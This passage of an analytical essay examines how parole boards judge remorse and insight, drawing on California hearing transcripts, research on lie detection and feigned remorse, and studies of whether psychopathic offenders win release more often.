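Shammas observed 20 hearings at one California men's prison in 2015 and 2016 and saw ten of the state's 12 commissioners. The board granted parole in five hearings and denied it in 11. The other four were either waived by the prisoner or postponed by the board. The word "insight" occurs 141 times in the transcripts, about seven times per hearing. The grant rate means little because the sample is small and the prison authorities decided which hearings he could attend. The exchanges are more useful because they show commissioners doing what others described in interviews.

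One man had spent 26 years in a security housing unit, where prisoners live in almost complete isolation. The commissioner conceded that the man had had little access to courses, yet the deputy commissioner criticised him for lacking a relapse prevention plan and called him "in many ways not a grown-up man". A panel doubted another prisoner's faith because, before joining his religion, he had once eaten a hamburger, apparently against its teaching. A third had attended a twelve-step addiction programme but couldn't say what he had put in his "moral inventory", one of its exercises. Asking him about it was a reasonable test, because someone who has done the exercise should remember something about it, but a man who did it and can't talk about it could still fail.

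Shammas argues that hearings reward the ability to speak reflectively in the way officials prefer, an ability that depends on education, class and health. The panel can also consult the case file during the hearing, while the applicant may not have been able to study it, so he can sound less convincing about his own crime than people who weren't there. One panel confronted a man about 39 arrests that turned out to be a clerical error. It eventually accepted the correction, but a less confident applicant might not have pressed the point, and a panel might easily have blamed his denial on poor insight.

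Twenty hearings are too few to show how much remorse affects the result. Young, Mukamal and Favre-Bulle (2016) tested this with transcripts of California life prisoners' hearings from 2007 to 2010. According to Bronnimann, they found that expressing remorse had no significant effect on the decision. That seems to contradict what the commissioners said. Panels may have judged remorse by tone and expression, which transcripts leave out. Or nearly every applicant may have apologised, so that an apology did little to set anyone apart, even if failing to apologise would have ruined an applicant's chances.

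Frederic Reamer, a former member of Rhode Island's parole board, called remorse essential but said it did not guarantee release. David Tidmarsh, a psychiatrist and former member of the English board, wrote that panels were unlikely to parole someone who had not accepted responsibility, and were only slightly less reluctant to parole someone who showed no remorse.

In the same California transcripts, applicants whom psychologists rated low risk on every measure were more than twice as likely to get parole as those with at least one higher rating. Some of those measures include remorse or insight, so the ratings also depend partly on how the applicant presents himself. Racial disparities in the psychologists' reports can also carry over into parole decisions.

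*The Recon Approach* (2021), by Kristen Bell and her co-authors, proposes using software to extract information from about 35,000 California hearing transcripts and find decisions that look out of line with similar cases, so that someone can reconsider them. This could expose inconsistency that nobody would notice by reading one file at a time. It can't establish which of two inconsistent decisions was right, or take account of facial expressions, which transcripts don't record.

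### The innocent prisoner's dilemma

A board that demands remorse assumes that the applicant committed the crime. The prisoner in *Silmon v. Travis* (2000) had been allowed to plead guilty to manslaughter without admitting that he had killed his wife. The parole board later refused to release him because he lacked remorse and accepted no responsibility, and New York's highest court upheld the refusal.

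Medwed (2008) argues in *The Innocent Prisoner's Dilemma* that a wrongly convicted prisoner who maintains his innocence seems to be in denial, which lowers his chance of release. If he falsely confesses and apologises, he looks like a guilty man who has reformed. An honest innocent prisoner therefore does worse than a guilty one who expresses remorse.

If an innocent prisoner falsely admits guilt to a parole board, prosecutors in some states, including Utah, may obtain the admission and use it against him when he tries to overturn his conviction. Yet the printed form Utah's board uses to explain its decisions lists complete acceptance of responsibility in the applicant's favour and denial or minimisation against him. Medwed cites the case of Thomas Doswell. Pennsylvania's board refused him parole four times in eight years because he would not take responsibility for a crime, and a DNA test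 later cleared him of it.

Boards have reasons for this practice. Courts decide guilt, and a panel with an afternoon and no investigators is badly placed to retry a case. Prisoners who insist on their innocence may also be lying. Benjamin LaGuer, convicted of rape in Massachusetts, maintained his innocence for years and won prominent supporters before DNA tests linked him to the crime.

According to official figures for Britain in 2003, prisoners who maintained their innocence got parole in 24% of cases, against 51% of all applications. Denial may not explain the whole difference, because prisoners who deny guilt may have committed different crimes or missed courses that require an admission. The 24% also shows that denial doesn't rule out parole. Shammas writes that in California prisoners who maintain their innocence are always refused in practice, even though the rules forbid the board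 to require a confession. That claim rests on twenty hearings, which are too few to support "always", and Bronnimann notes that some prisoners who maintain their innocence do get parole.

Medwed argues that boards should take claims of innocence seriously because making one so badly hurts an applicant's chances of release. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 applicants are innocent, and 80% of the innocent and 10% of the guilty deny the crime. The board then hears 135 denials, 40 of them true. A denial therefore raises the chance of innocence from 5% to about 30%. That is a good reason to refer the case to someone who can investigate it, but not to release the applicant as innocent, because about seven in ten of those who deny the crime are guilty.

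He also suggests that boards separate admissions of guilt from expressions of empathy. An innocent man can feel sorry for the victim without confessing, and a board could ask him about that. Applicants would no doubt learn to answer this question too, but it would not require an innocent person to lie.

### Do remorseful people reoffend less?

Boards justify their attention to remorse mainly by saying that remorse makes a new crime less likely. The evidence is mixed and depends on how researchers measured remorse. Bronnimann describes a 1988 study of people on probation and a 2000 study of psychiatric assessments of violent offenders in Canada, neither of which found a significant link between remorse and reoffending. But two studies of restorative justice conferences, where young offenders meet their victims, found that offenders who expressed remorse were less likely to reoffend.

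Studies of private feelings give clearer results. For *Guilt and Shame as Predictors of Recidivism* (2008), Hosser, Windzio and Greve repeatedly interviewed 1,243 young prisoners in Germany about how often they felt guilt and shame. Frequent guilt predicted less reoffending after release, and frequent shame predicted more. A person who feels guilty about what he did may want to make amends, while one who feels ashamed of what he is may want to hide or blame somebody else.

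In *Two Faces of Shame*, Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez (2014) followed more than 300 people for a year after their release from an American jail. Those prone to guilt reoffended less. Proneness to shame was associated with more reoffending where it led people to blame others and with less where it did not, so it made no overall difference.

These results support the idea that guilt matters, but a parole board can't assume they apply to its hearings. The prisoners were answering researchers, who could not release them, so they had far less reason to exaggerate than applicants do at a hearing. Even if felt guilt is linked to later conduct, the link could therefore be of little use to the panel. The two studies that found no significant link relied on remorse in probation and psychiatric assessments, which are closer to a parole hearing, but two older studies are weak evidence for a firm conclusion.

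Even sincere remorse may not last. Reamer told Bronnimann that he often saw prisoners express what he took to be genuine remorse, leave, and return a year later for a similar crime. Most had struggled with addiction. An Arizona official said of prisoners who swear to stay sober, "They always say that and they mean it too." If she was right, those prisoners would have passed a perfect lie detector test, and many would still have relapsed.

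Denial does not appear to predict reoffending among sexual offenders, the group in which researchers have tested it most thoroughly, although it should be the clearest warning sign if boards are right about responsibility. Hanson and Bussière (1998), in *Predicting Relapse*, combined 61 follow-up studies and found practically no relationship between denying a sexual offence and committing another. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2005) found the same in a larger review. Young and Chimowitz cite work by Hood, Shute and colleagues in which people labelled deniers were among the least likely to reoffend.

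Several things could explain why denial isn't a stronger sign of danger. Some people who deny guilt are innocent. Others may deny what they did because they know it was disgraceful, which doesn't suggest indifference. An average near zero can also hide differences between groups. Nunes and colleagues (2007), in *Denial Predicts Recidivism for Some Sexual Offenders*, found that denial was linked to more reoffending among men who had abused relatives, but not among those with unrelated victims. A board therefore shouldn't assume that someone is dangerous merely because he won't confess, although these studies did not cover murderers and so don't establish that denial is harmless in them.

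Commissioners' insistence that people find the cause of their crimes in themselves is open to a similar doubt. Young and Chimowitz describe interviews by the criminologist Shadd Maruna, who in 2001 compared people who had given up crime with people who continued. Those who had stopped were more likely to attribute their past crimes to outside and temporary causes, while persistent offenders tended to feel doomed. An excuse may help someone believe that he is not criminal by nature. But Maruna interviewed people after they had either stopped or continued, and stopping may have changed how they explained the past. His findings therefore justify testing the commissioners' rule but not reversing it.

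### Can board members see remorse?

Remorse may predict good behaviour, but that does not help a board that cannot recognise it. The psychiatrist Rocksheng Zhong and his colleagues (2014) interviewed judges in Connecticut about how they recognise remorse. Bronnimann, drawing on Zhong's later account of 23 such interviews, reports that judges interpreted the same behaviour in opposite ways. Some thought a hanging head showed remorse, while others thought it showed a lack of remorse. Eye contact could seem respectful or disrespectful, and silence could suggest shyness, mental illness or detachment. Some believed real remorse appears straight after the crime, while others accepted that it might take years.

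These judges sentence defendants and don't decide parole, and they were describing their views, not judging the same defendant. But a bowed head can't be reliable evidence both for and against remorse. If parole board members differ as much, a decision may depend partly on which members hear the case. Training would help only if we knew which reading was correct, and laboratory work on faked remorse has not yet produced a cue that boards can use during a hearing.

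Trained assessors also disagree about remorse. Bronnimann cites a field trial in which raters scored Swedish prisoners on the PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist. Overall agreement was moderately good, but the reliability of the lack-of-remorse item was only 0.51, with a wide margin of error. On the usual interpretation, about half of the variation in those scores reflected real differences between prisoners, and the rest came from the raters and chance. Board members, who usually have less time and no scoring manual, are unlikely to do better.

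Some errors probably affect the same people repeatedly. Antipsychotic drugs can flatten a person's expression, and in *Riggins v. Nevada* (1992) Justice Anthony Kennedy warned that a medicated defendant might be unable to show remorse. Young people may act tough out of habit. Bronnimann gives the example of a man who says he knew his friends were leading him astray but went along to impress them and feel in control. One board member might hear this as an excuse and another as a perceptive account of how he came to kill. Bronnimann suggests that the difference could depend on the listener's own class background, but acknowledges that this is conjecture.

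Perceived remorse influences people, whether or not the perception is accurate. In a 1976 experiment, participants recommended sentences four to seven years shorter for a drunk driver who had killed a pedestrian if he was remorseful. A review of 16 such experiments found that remorse improved opinions of the offender and reduced the recommended punishment, though less so for serious crimes. The effect may be smaller at parole hearings, because the participants were not board members and many California applicants have committed murder.

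### The case for weighing remorse anyway

Remorse can matter for reasons other than prediction. Bronnimann also considers the view that a person who condemns his own crime deserves less punishment than one who is proud of it. A hearing can give victims an acknowledgement that they never received at trial. It can also be a public ritual in which the offender accepts the community's rules before he rejoins it. On this last view, sincerity matters less because even a reluctant apology affirms those rules.

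These are serious arguments, and they apply wherever the law lets a board consider punishment or the victim's interests as well as risk. They fit California badly, because the state's Supreme Court requires refusals to rest on current danger. A commissioner there may think an unrepentant man deserves more time, but he has to justify a refusal by predicting that the man would be dangerous if released.

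One of the two options Bronnimann offers boards is to stop considering remorse. Deleting it from a list of factors would not be enough, since New York's list omits it and the board considers it anyway. She proposes explicitly instructing boards not to consider remorse and explaining why it is so hard to judge. She suggests that ending the interview would probably do the most to reduce the influence of remorse. That would also remove an applicant's chance to correct a mistake such as the 39 arrests, unless he could do it in writing.

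Boards could try to judge remorse better by agreeing on a definition, allowing more time, and writing down their reasons before announcing a decision. Agreement would make decisions more consistent, but not more accurate if board members all misread the same cue. The psychologist Michael Proeve and the legal scholar Steven Tudor recommend looking for signs of remorse that persist over time and across situations. Faking remorse for an hour is easier than keeping up years of payments to a victim's family, although a prisoner with no money cannot make such payments.

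## Experiments on detecting lies and feigned remorse

Parole records can't show how often boards mistake feigned remorse for real remorse, because nobody can check what an applicant felt. In a laboratory, researchers can have some people lie and others tell the truth, then ask observers to judge who is lying. The researchers know whether each statement is true, but the liars usually have far less at stake than an applicant.

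### How well people spot lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 published and unpublished reports in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The observers had no lie detector, no training from the experimenters and no way to check what the speakers said. They typically heard each speaker for less than a minute. On average, 54% of their judgements were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

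A board with the same accuracy would learn very little from its impressions. Suppose 1,000 applicants say they are sorry and 300 are feigning. The board suspects 47% of the feigners, or 141 people, and 39% of the sincere applicants, or 273 people. Only 34% of those it suspects are feigning, compared with 30% of all applicants. Of the 586 people it believes, 27% are feigning. If it refused everyone it suspected, it would hold 273 sincere people and still release more than half of the feigners.

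Bond and DePaulo warn against entirely dismissing people's ability to detect lies. Relative to how much observers differ from one another, their average advantage over guessing is larger than most effects that social psychologists study. That is good evidence that the ability exists, but a board needs to know how often it will misjudge the people who appear before it.

Experience doesn't seem to make people much better at detecting lies. In 20 comparisons where experts and other people judged the same statements, the experts did no better. Bond and DePaulo counted police officers, judges and psychiatrists, among others, as experts. Across the wider set of studies, experts were slightly more suspicious, but groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more true statements.

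Several features of a parole hearing probably make honesty harder to judge. In experiments that varied preparation, observers found it harder to tell lies from truths when speakers had time to prepare, and parole applicants may have years. Speakers with a strong reason to be believed also looked less honest, whether or not they were lying. Observers watching silent video believed 47% of these speakers, compared with 54% of those with no special motive. Sincere applicants who badly want to be released may therefore seem dishonest.

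Meeting the speaker made people more trusting but no more accurate. Across studies, people judging someone they had just talked to judged 65% of statements true, while onlookers judged about 56% true. The old English system, in which the person who interviewed the prisoner had no vote, might have limited the effect of this trust, unless the interviewer passed it on to the panel in the report.

Observers who saw a speaker without hearing him detected lies no better than chance, while those who only read a transcript did about as well as those who both saw and heard him. If this holds for parole, a board that moves from face-to-face hearings to video loses little ability to detect lies.

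Observers who had already seen a speaker got 56% of their judgements right, compared with 52% for those who had not. A board member who meets the same applicant at several hearings could benefit in the same way, though the experiments did not involve gaps of several years between meetings.

### Training parole officers

In *Truth, Lies, and Videotape*, Porter, Woodworth and Birt (2000) tested how well 32 Canadian federal parole officers could detect lies. The officers watched videos of 12 people describing personal experiences, half of which were invented. They judged six videos before a day of training and six after it. Five weeks later, 20 of the officers returned for a second day and judged another 12, again with training in between.

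The officers' average accuracy rose from 40.4%, which was worse than guessing, to 76.7% on the last six videos. If a board could correctly judge 77% of both liars and truth-tellers, it would suspect 231 of the 300 feigners in the earlier example and 161 of the 700 sincere applicants. It would have good reason to take its impressions seriously, because about 59% of those it suspected would be feigning, compared with 11% of those it believed.

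Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) nevertheless cite this study among those showing that training brings only small and unreliable improvements. The student comparison groups partly support their caution. One group watched the same 24 videos without training or feedback, and it started at or below chance but reached 62.5% on the final set. Practice, or an easier final set, could therefore explain much of the officers' gain. The officers finished 14 percentage points ahead of these students, which is less than one extra correct answer for every six videos.

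The other two student groups learned after each judgement whether they had been right, and one of them also received information about research-supported signs of lying. Both groups became significantly better at judging than the students who got no help. Feedback alone improved performance, so a day's instruction may not be necessary. Feedback might teach people which signs to trust, or just make them more careful.

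Parole boards can't easily provide that feedback. A member who believes an applicant may learn years later whether he reoffended, but that doesn't prove whether his remorse was real. Training on recordings with known answers would avoid this problem, but the skill would have to carry over from strangers telling short stories to prisoners discussing their crimes. The officers scored 76.7% immediately after a second day of training, so the result doesn't show how long the skill would last without a refresher. Porter and colleagues tested the officers on videos, not on their parole recommendations.

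### What false remorse looks like

An applicant can describe his crime accurately and feign only his distress about it. Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues studied feigned remorse by filming people as they described real wrongs they had committed, some with genuine remorse and some pretending to feel it. They then analysed nearly 300,000 frames of video.

People feigning remorse showed a wider range of emotions than sincere speakers. According to UBC Okanagan's account, they were more likely to show anger and contempt. They more often went straight from a negative expression to another emotion, whereas sincere speakers more often returned to a neutral expression first. People feigning remorse also hesitated more when speaking.

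These differences may be real but of little use in a hearing. The researchers found them by examining the film frame by frame, which doesn't show that an untrained observer would notice them at normal speed or interpret them correctly. An applicant may also look angry because he is angry with himself, or hesitate because a commissioner has just interrupted him. To use hesitation as evidence, a panel would need to know how that applicant speaks when he is telling the truth under pressure.

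Liars differ in how they behave, which complicates any search for signs of lying. Porter and ten Brinke (2010), in *The truth about lies*, note that liars tend to make fewer of the hand gestures that accompany speech. Saddam Hussein gestured less when he lied in a television interview, but Bill Clinton wagged his finger repeatedly while denying his affair with Monica Lewinsky. Porter and ten Brinke also examined micro-expressions, very brief flashes of emotion that some security training treats as a sign of deceit. These appeared in only 2% of nearly 700 expressions, and some of those expressions were genuine. Porter and ten Brinke recommend watching several kinds of behaviour together and looking for changes from how the person normally acts, ideally on video that the assessor can replay.

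In a meta-analysis of 144 samples, Hartwig and Bond examined how well several behavioural cues together could predict whether someone was lying. However, such measurements can contain more information than a person can use. A formula can weigh recorded pauses, gestures and expressions one by one, but a board member has to notice them while listening to the answer and thinking of the next question.

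Studies of ordinary observers give mixed results. In *The Damaging Effects of Perceived Crocodile Tears for a Crier's Image* (van Roeyen, Riem and colleagues, 2020), 202 people watched eight silent clips of crying adults, four real and four acted. They classified 57% of the clips correctly, recognising 62% of the real tears but only about 52% of the acted ones. The clips lasted only two to seven seconds, which gave viewers little evidence to judge by, and the fake criers were actors.

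The viewers' opinion of the person crying depended much more on whether they believed the tears than on whether the tears were real. On a 100-point scale for reliability, they gave an average of 55 to people whose tears they believed and 27 to those they thought were faking. People whose tears were in fact genuine averaged 43, and those who were faking averaged 41. Some of the larger gap is unsurprising, since people trust someone less when they think he is faking. But a board member who wrongly decides that an applicant's tears are fake may then also doubt his job offer and his account of his drinking.

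In Baker's doctoral research, *The elusive moral construct* (2018), observers did better. Their ratings of how remorseful and sincere people were, and how likely they were to reoffend, distinguished genuine from false remorse. But the experiments used minor wrongs with little at stake. Baker also could not identify the behaviour that gave the false remorse away, so it is hard to say whether the same information would be available in a parole hearing.

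The people whose deception boards most need to detect may also be unusually convincing. In *The Mask of Sanity Revisited*, Book, Methot and colleagues (2015) asked students to talk about something they should have felt sorry for but did not. Other students rated how genuine the speakers seemed, and speakers with more of the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy received higher ratings.

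Book and colleagues then showed students videos of four violent offenders feigning remorse as they told stories. The two offenders with high scores on the same traits seemed more genuine than the other two. With only four offenders, the difference could easily reflect something else about two of the speakers, such as a pleasant voice or a better story. Because all four were feigning, the study does not show how their performances would have compared with real remorse. The earlier result involved more speakers, but they were students who did not need to persuade anyone to release them.

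### Mock parole boards

Mock parole experiments test whether a display of remorse changes the decision, not whether observers can tell that it is false. Researchers give people versions of an invented case that differ in one detail and ask whether they would grant parole. If 60% would release a man who apologises and 45% would release him when he doesn't, the apology caused the difference, provided that people were randomly assigned to the versions. Researchers can't isolate the effect of an apology this way in real hearings, because applicants who apologise also differ from others in their records, their lawyers and much else.

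*The Psychology of Parole Decision-Making* (2024), a review of legal and other influences on boards, cites several relevant experiments. Estrada-Reynolds and colleagues (2016) compared the importance of saying sorry with that of having "paid your dues". ElBassiouny, Ayala and Sircy (2022) examined the effects of a prisoner's race or ethnicity, mental health and religious conversion in prison, which, like remorse, can be feigned.

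An effect in these experiments would show that a statement can sway people, but not that they were wrong to be swayed. The prisoner is invented, so there is no later conduct to compare with the decision, and no fact about whether he was sincere unless the researchers write one into the case. The participants also know that nobody will blame them if a prisoner they release commits murder. Real board members can be blamed, so they might give an apology less weight, or they might give it more because they want a respectable reason for a decision they already favour.

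In a related test from Baker's research, set in a sentencing hearing, observers saw more remorse in offenders' statements that combined genuine facial distress with words of empathy for the victim. An applicant can learn the words from a course or a lawyer. Facial distress may be harder to produce on demand, but van Roeyen's results suggest that viewers often can't tell when it is faked.

### A rehearsed applicant with years to lose

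Porter and ten Brinke point out that people often miss lies even when a lot depends on them. They also describe why such lies might be easier to detect than others. A person hiding a serious crime has to keep his story straight while controlling his fear, and some of that strain might show. But police officers who watched real people appealing on television for missing relatives did no better than chance at spotting the liars, some of whom had killed the relatives they were appealing for.

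Public appeals are closer to a parole hearing than most laboratory lies are, because the speaker's freedom may depend on being believed. In *Darwin the detective*, ten Brinke compared sincere and deceptive behaviour in footage of 78 people making emotional pleas. However, researchers usually identify the liars in such footage from later evidence, so the most successful liars may be missing from the sample or counted as sincere.

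A pleader may also have had only days to prepare, whereas criminal offenders sometimes repeat a major lie for years. Porter and ten Brinke cite research in which offenders found that lying took less effort than other people did. By his fifth hearing, an applicant may have told the same false story so often that it causes him no visible strain. A truthful applicant has rehearsed too, so a board can't tell the two apart by how fluently they speak. Experiments on students who had a few minutes to prepare a lie are a poor guide to how either applicant will behave.

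Experimenters also label each statement as either honest or deceptive, and remorse often doesn't fit either label. An applicant may regret the killing, exaggerate how often he thinks about the victim, and mostly be upset about the years he has lost. He may also have persuaded himself that he has changed. Observers can't be right or wrong about whether he is lying until someone decides which of these things to judge him on.

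Unlike laboratory observers, a board can question someone for an hour, compare his answers with earlier hearings and check what he says. Board members also have strong reasons to take care, whereas observers in most of the studies that Bond and DePaulo combined had no particular incentive to be accurate. But motivation alone may not help. Porter and ten Brinke report an experiment in which highly motivated observers became less accurate and more confident. The laboratory accuracy rate of 54% is a good reason not to assume that board members can recognise sincerity by watching and listening, but because boards work under different conditions, it is not an estimate of how often they are right.

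### Asking before revealing the evidence

When people explain how they discovered a lie in everyday life, they rarely mention how the liar behaved at the time. According to research cited by Bond and DePaulo, they usually found out days, weeks or months later, often from physical evidence or another person. A more promising way to question an applicant also relies on evidence. The interviewer asks about something he can check, without first revealing what he knows. Researchers call this *strategic use of evidence*.

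Suppose an applicant says he has left his gang, but the prison's visitor log shows that a member visited him in March. If the panel begins by showing him the log, he can say that the visitor was his cousin and they talked about a funeral, whether or not that is true. The panel could instead ask who has visited him this year and whether he has seen anyone from his old life, then ask about any innocent explanations it can think of, and only afterwards show him the log. A man with nothing to hide has little reason to leave the visit out, while one who is hiding gang ties has to decide whether to mention it without knowing what the panel has seen.

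The method's value depends on how differently the two groups answer. In an invented example, 100 applicants have had such a visit, and 40 of them are still involved with a gang. If 28 of those 40 deny the visit, along with six of the other 60, then 82% of the people who deny it are still involved, compared with 18% of those who admit it. In this example, the answers separate the groups far better than the laboratory rates did for feigned remorse, and nobody has to interpret the applicants' body language.

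The panel still has to find out why an answer contradicts the file. An applicant may have forgotten a short visit, or denied an innocent one because he feared how it would look. The file may also be wrong. A California panel confronted a man with a record of 39 arrests he had never had. Applicants therefore need to see the evidence and answer it before the panel decides. Where the rules let them read the whole file before a hearing, the panel will have less evidence to withhold, and fairness may well matter more than surprising the applicant.

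The method also works only when there is a fact to check. A panel can find out whether a man finished the course he credits with changing him, or wrote letters to the victim's family as he says he did, but it has no record of whether he meant what he wrote.

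## Release records of offenders with psychopathic traits

Release records don't show who was lying, so researchers have studied people with psychopathic traits, who have a reputation for lying easily and well. They also reoffend more than other offenders, so a board that judges risk accurately should release them less often. If it releases them more often, they may be fooling it.

### How assessors score psychopathy

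The PCL-R has 20 items. An assessor scores each one 0 if it doesn't fit the person, 1 if it fits partly and 2 if it fits well, so totals run from 0 to 40. The assessor normally bases these ratings on a long interview and a review of official records. Many researchers classify people who score 30 or more as psychopaths, while others use a cutoff of 25, so the same person's classification can depend on the study.

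The items form two broad factors. The *interpersonal-affective* factor covers traits such as superficial charm, grandiosity, manipulation, shallow emotion and lack of remorse. The *lifestyle-antisocial* factor covers impulsiveness, irresponsibility, juvenile delinquency and a varied criminal record. An assessor can find much of the second factor in the file, but has to form an opinion of the person to score the first. If charm helps offenders get released, interpersonal-affective scores should predict release better than lifestyle-antisocial scores do.

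*Promoting a Safe Environment in Our Cities* describes a Canadian follow-up in which about 80% of offenders who scored high for psychopathic traits had reoffended within three years of release, compared with around 30% of low scorers.

The PCL-R is an awkward tool for studying deception because a man who convinces the psychologist that he is sorry gets a low score on the "lack of remorse" item, unless something in his records contradicts him. The most skilful manipulators may therefore end up in the comparison group, and a study of high scorers mostly covers people whose manipulation somebody has already noticed.

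### The Canadian files

The best-known evidence that psychopathic applicants fool boards comes from Porter, ten Brinke and Wilson (2009), in *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders*. They reviewed the files of 310 men in Canadian federal prisons, 90 of whom scored in the psychopathic range. They expected psychopathic sexual offenders to win release despite their records, by performing convincingly at the hearing, and then to do badly after release.

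Men who scored high for psychopathic traits were about 2.5 times as likely as the other men to get conditional release. *Early release too easy for psychopaths* (Spears, 2010) gives the ratio as 2.43 for sexual offenders and 2.79 for everyone else. The high scorers returned to prison after about one year, while the others tended to return after two, according to *Get out of jail early in Canada* (Maclean's).

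The phrase "2.5 times more likely" in the study's abstract could refer to either rates or odds. Suppose 20% of the other men were released. Then half of the psychopathic men were released if the ratio compares rates, but only about 38% if it compares odds (the chance of release divided by the chance of refusal). The abstract doesn't give the percentages needed to tell which reading is correct.

It also doesn't specify the type of conditional release. In Canada that can mean day parole, full parole or statutory release, the supervised release that most prisoners get automatically after two-thirds of their sentence. The figure probably leaves out statutory release, since the study's official summary describes success in "applications", and prisoners don't have to apply for statutory release. If it were included, nearly everyone in both groups would also have been released, which would rule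 out a 2.5-fold difference in rates.

That leaves day parole and full parole. For the non-sexual offenders, 2.79 could be a ratio of release rates only if no more than 36% of the non-psychopathic men were released. This is plausible for full parole, which the Canadian board now grants in about 31% of its decisions. The recent rate for day parole, 77%, is too high, but the men in the study were in prison in the mid-1990s, when the rate may have been lower. If the study counted day parole, 2.5 is more likely to be a ratio of odds, and the release rates differed by less than most readers of the headline would assume.

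### Did they talk their way out?

Porter and colleagues concluded that psychopathic offenders are highly proficient at persuading parole boards to release them. But they worked from files, and nobody watched the hearings or rated how persuasive the applicants were. They used persuasion to explain the result but did not measure it.

Some other explanations for the gap don't fit the data. The psychopathic men had committed more violent and more non-violent offences than the rest, so cleaner criminal records can't explain it. Good conduct in prison probably doesn't explain it either, because psychopathy is generally associated with misconduct there. The mix of sexual and non-sexual offenders can't account for the gap, which was about as large in each group. The board is also unlikely to have picked out the safer men among the high scorers, given how soon those it released returned to prison.

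The number of applications is a more serious problem. A man who fails after a year returns to prison and can apply again, so he has more chances to get parole than someone who stays out. Suppose the board grants 30% of all applications, regardless of the applicant's charm. A man who applies once has a 30% chance of being released, while a man who applies three times has a 66% chance of being released at least once. This would matter a great deal if the researchers compared the share of men who ever got parole, but not if they compared the share of applications that succeeded, as the official summary might suggest.

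The men's sentences could also matter. A man serving three years for fraud reaches his parole date sooner than a man serving life for murder, and may seem less dangerous to the board. Psychopathic offenders commit many kinds of crime, so the two groups may well have been serving different sentences. Splitting the men into sexual and non-sexual offenders doesn't solve this problem, because the non-sexual group could include both fraudsters and murderers.

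It also matters whether the board knew the scores. If members read that an applicant scored 34 on the PCL-R and released him anyway, he, or someone speaking for him, persuaded them despite an explicit warning. If the score was not in the file, or a researcher worked it out afterwards, the board may have lacked useful information. Porter's remedy of training staff to recognise psychopathy and fake emotion would help more in the second case, but giving the board the score might then help as much for less money.

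Even if persuasion is the right explanation, the offenders may have mainly persuaded people other than the board. Porter told Spears that he didn't want to pick on the parole board, because it also receives therapy and case management reports, and psychopaths are "probably putting on a good show for everyone". Some British evidence makes this plausible. In *Risk assessment in parole decisions*, Forde (2014) studied 100 life prisoners in England and Wales and found that parole decisions were related to the recommendations of psychologists and probation officers, especially the probation officer outside the prison. Those recommendations were related to the more subjective parts of the risk assessments. An applicant who impressed his probation officer might therefore gain more than one who impressed the panel, although Forde did not test whether anyone had been deceived.

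An earlier Canadian study casts some doubt on the idea that these men become more persuasive with practice. In *Investigation of the criminal and conditional release profiles of Canadian federal offenders*, Porter, Birt and Boer (2001) traced the criminal careers of 317 men, 93 of whom scored 30 or more. They compared charges with convictions at different ages and found no sign that the high scorers got better at manipulating the legal system. This is only indirect evidence about parole, since a conviction depends on witnesses and lawyers as well as on how persuasive the defendant is.

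In the same study, low scorers did better on release as they got older, but high scorers did worse. Boards have good reason to treat age as reassuring in most cases, but it may mislead them about high scorers.

### Massachusetts and California

A total score can't show whether charm helps, because a man can reach 30 with only moderate scores for charm and callousness if he scores high enough for lifestyle and criminal record. In *Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression*, Krstic, Harris and Knight (2021) separated the two factors for 207 men from the Massachusetts Treatment Center, an institution for sexual offenders whom the state considered dangerous. They examined which of the men the authorities had selected for gradual release.

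Interpersonal-affective scores were unrelated to the parole boards' decisions. Unexpectedly, men with higher lifestyle-antisocial scores were more likely to be selected for release. The two factors also interacted. Among men with high lifestyle-antisocial scores, those who were also more charming, manipulative and callous were less likely to be released. On Porter's account, these men should have been the most likely to get release, as they come closest to the textbook psychopath.

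I̶t is tempting to treat this as a refutation of the Canadian study, but the setting was very different.

Staff at a treatment centre watch a man for years, so one good hour in front of a panel has less influence. All 207 men were sexual offenders. In a sample that size, a correlation smaller than about 0.14 would not have been statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest effect of charm. It is unclear why impulsive, antisocial men had an advantage. One guess is that they had more often assaulted adults, and that boards were more afraid of men who had abused children.

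Psychopathy did not predict reoffending in this sample either, possibly because so many of the men had child victims. The Static-99, an actuarial tool for sexual offenders, did predict sexual reoffending. If the boards did favour some men with high psychopathy scores, there is no evidence that this made their decisions more dangerous.

*Influence of the HCR-20, LS/CMI, and PCL-R on Decisions About Parole Suitability* (Guy, Kusaj and colleagues, 2014) covers a much larger group: 5,181 California life prisoners whom psychologists assessed in 2009 and 2010, before the parole board decided their cases. The board granted parole to 11% of them. PCL-R scores had little influence on the decisions beyond that of the two other risk tools the psychologists used. But all three tools were clearly related to the psychologists' overall rating of risk, and people with a low rating were far more likely to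 get parole. High PCL-R scorers therefore probably did worse than other applicants, rather than 2.5 times better.

The psychologists' warnings may have kept charming prisoners from swaying the board. But the board refuses 89% of life prisoners, so a charming man has little chance of success anyway, and California differs from Canada in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of seeing the score.

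### Good behaviour in treatment

Boards learn how applicants present themselves partly through reports from treatment programmes. Porter warned that treatment may teach psychopathic men to appear remorseful and rehabilitated, and a 1999 study seemed to support him.

*Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and sex offender recidivism* (Seto and Barbaree, 1999) followed 283 sexual offenders for an average of 32 months after release. Treatment staff had rated their behaviour in sessions, the quality of their homework, their motivation and how much they had changed. Good behaviour in treatment was associated with more new violent or sexual offences, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Men who combined good behaviour with higher psychopathy scores were the most likely to reoffend, and were almost four times as likely as the other men to commit a serious new offence.

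That finding did not hold up when Barbaree followed the same men for longer, using more complete records from a national police database. In *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and recidivism* (2005), psychopathy still predicted reoffending, but behaviour in treatment did not, and psychopathy combined with good behaviour in treatment no longer carried any special risk. These results therefore give a board no reason to count a glowing treatment report against a psychopathic applicant.

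Further analysis showed that the change came from the quality of the records, not the longer follow-up. Suppose, for example, that 20 men in each of two equal groups reoffend, but the initial records include 16 of the reoffenders from one group and only four from the other. The first group then looks four times as dangerous, and the difference disappears when the missing offences are added.

A larger study suggested the opposite. *Sex Offenders' Response to Treatment and Its Association with Recidivism* (Langton, Barbaree and colleagues, 2006) followed 418 men for an average of five years. Among those who scored 25 or more on the PCL-R, the men who responded badly to treatment committed new sexual offences sooner. The link was no longer significant once the researchers excluded men who had not completed the programme, so it may mostly reflect a higher risk of reoffending among men who drop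 out.

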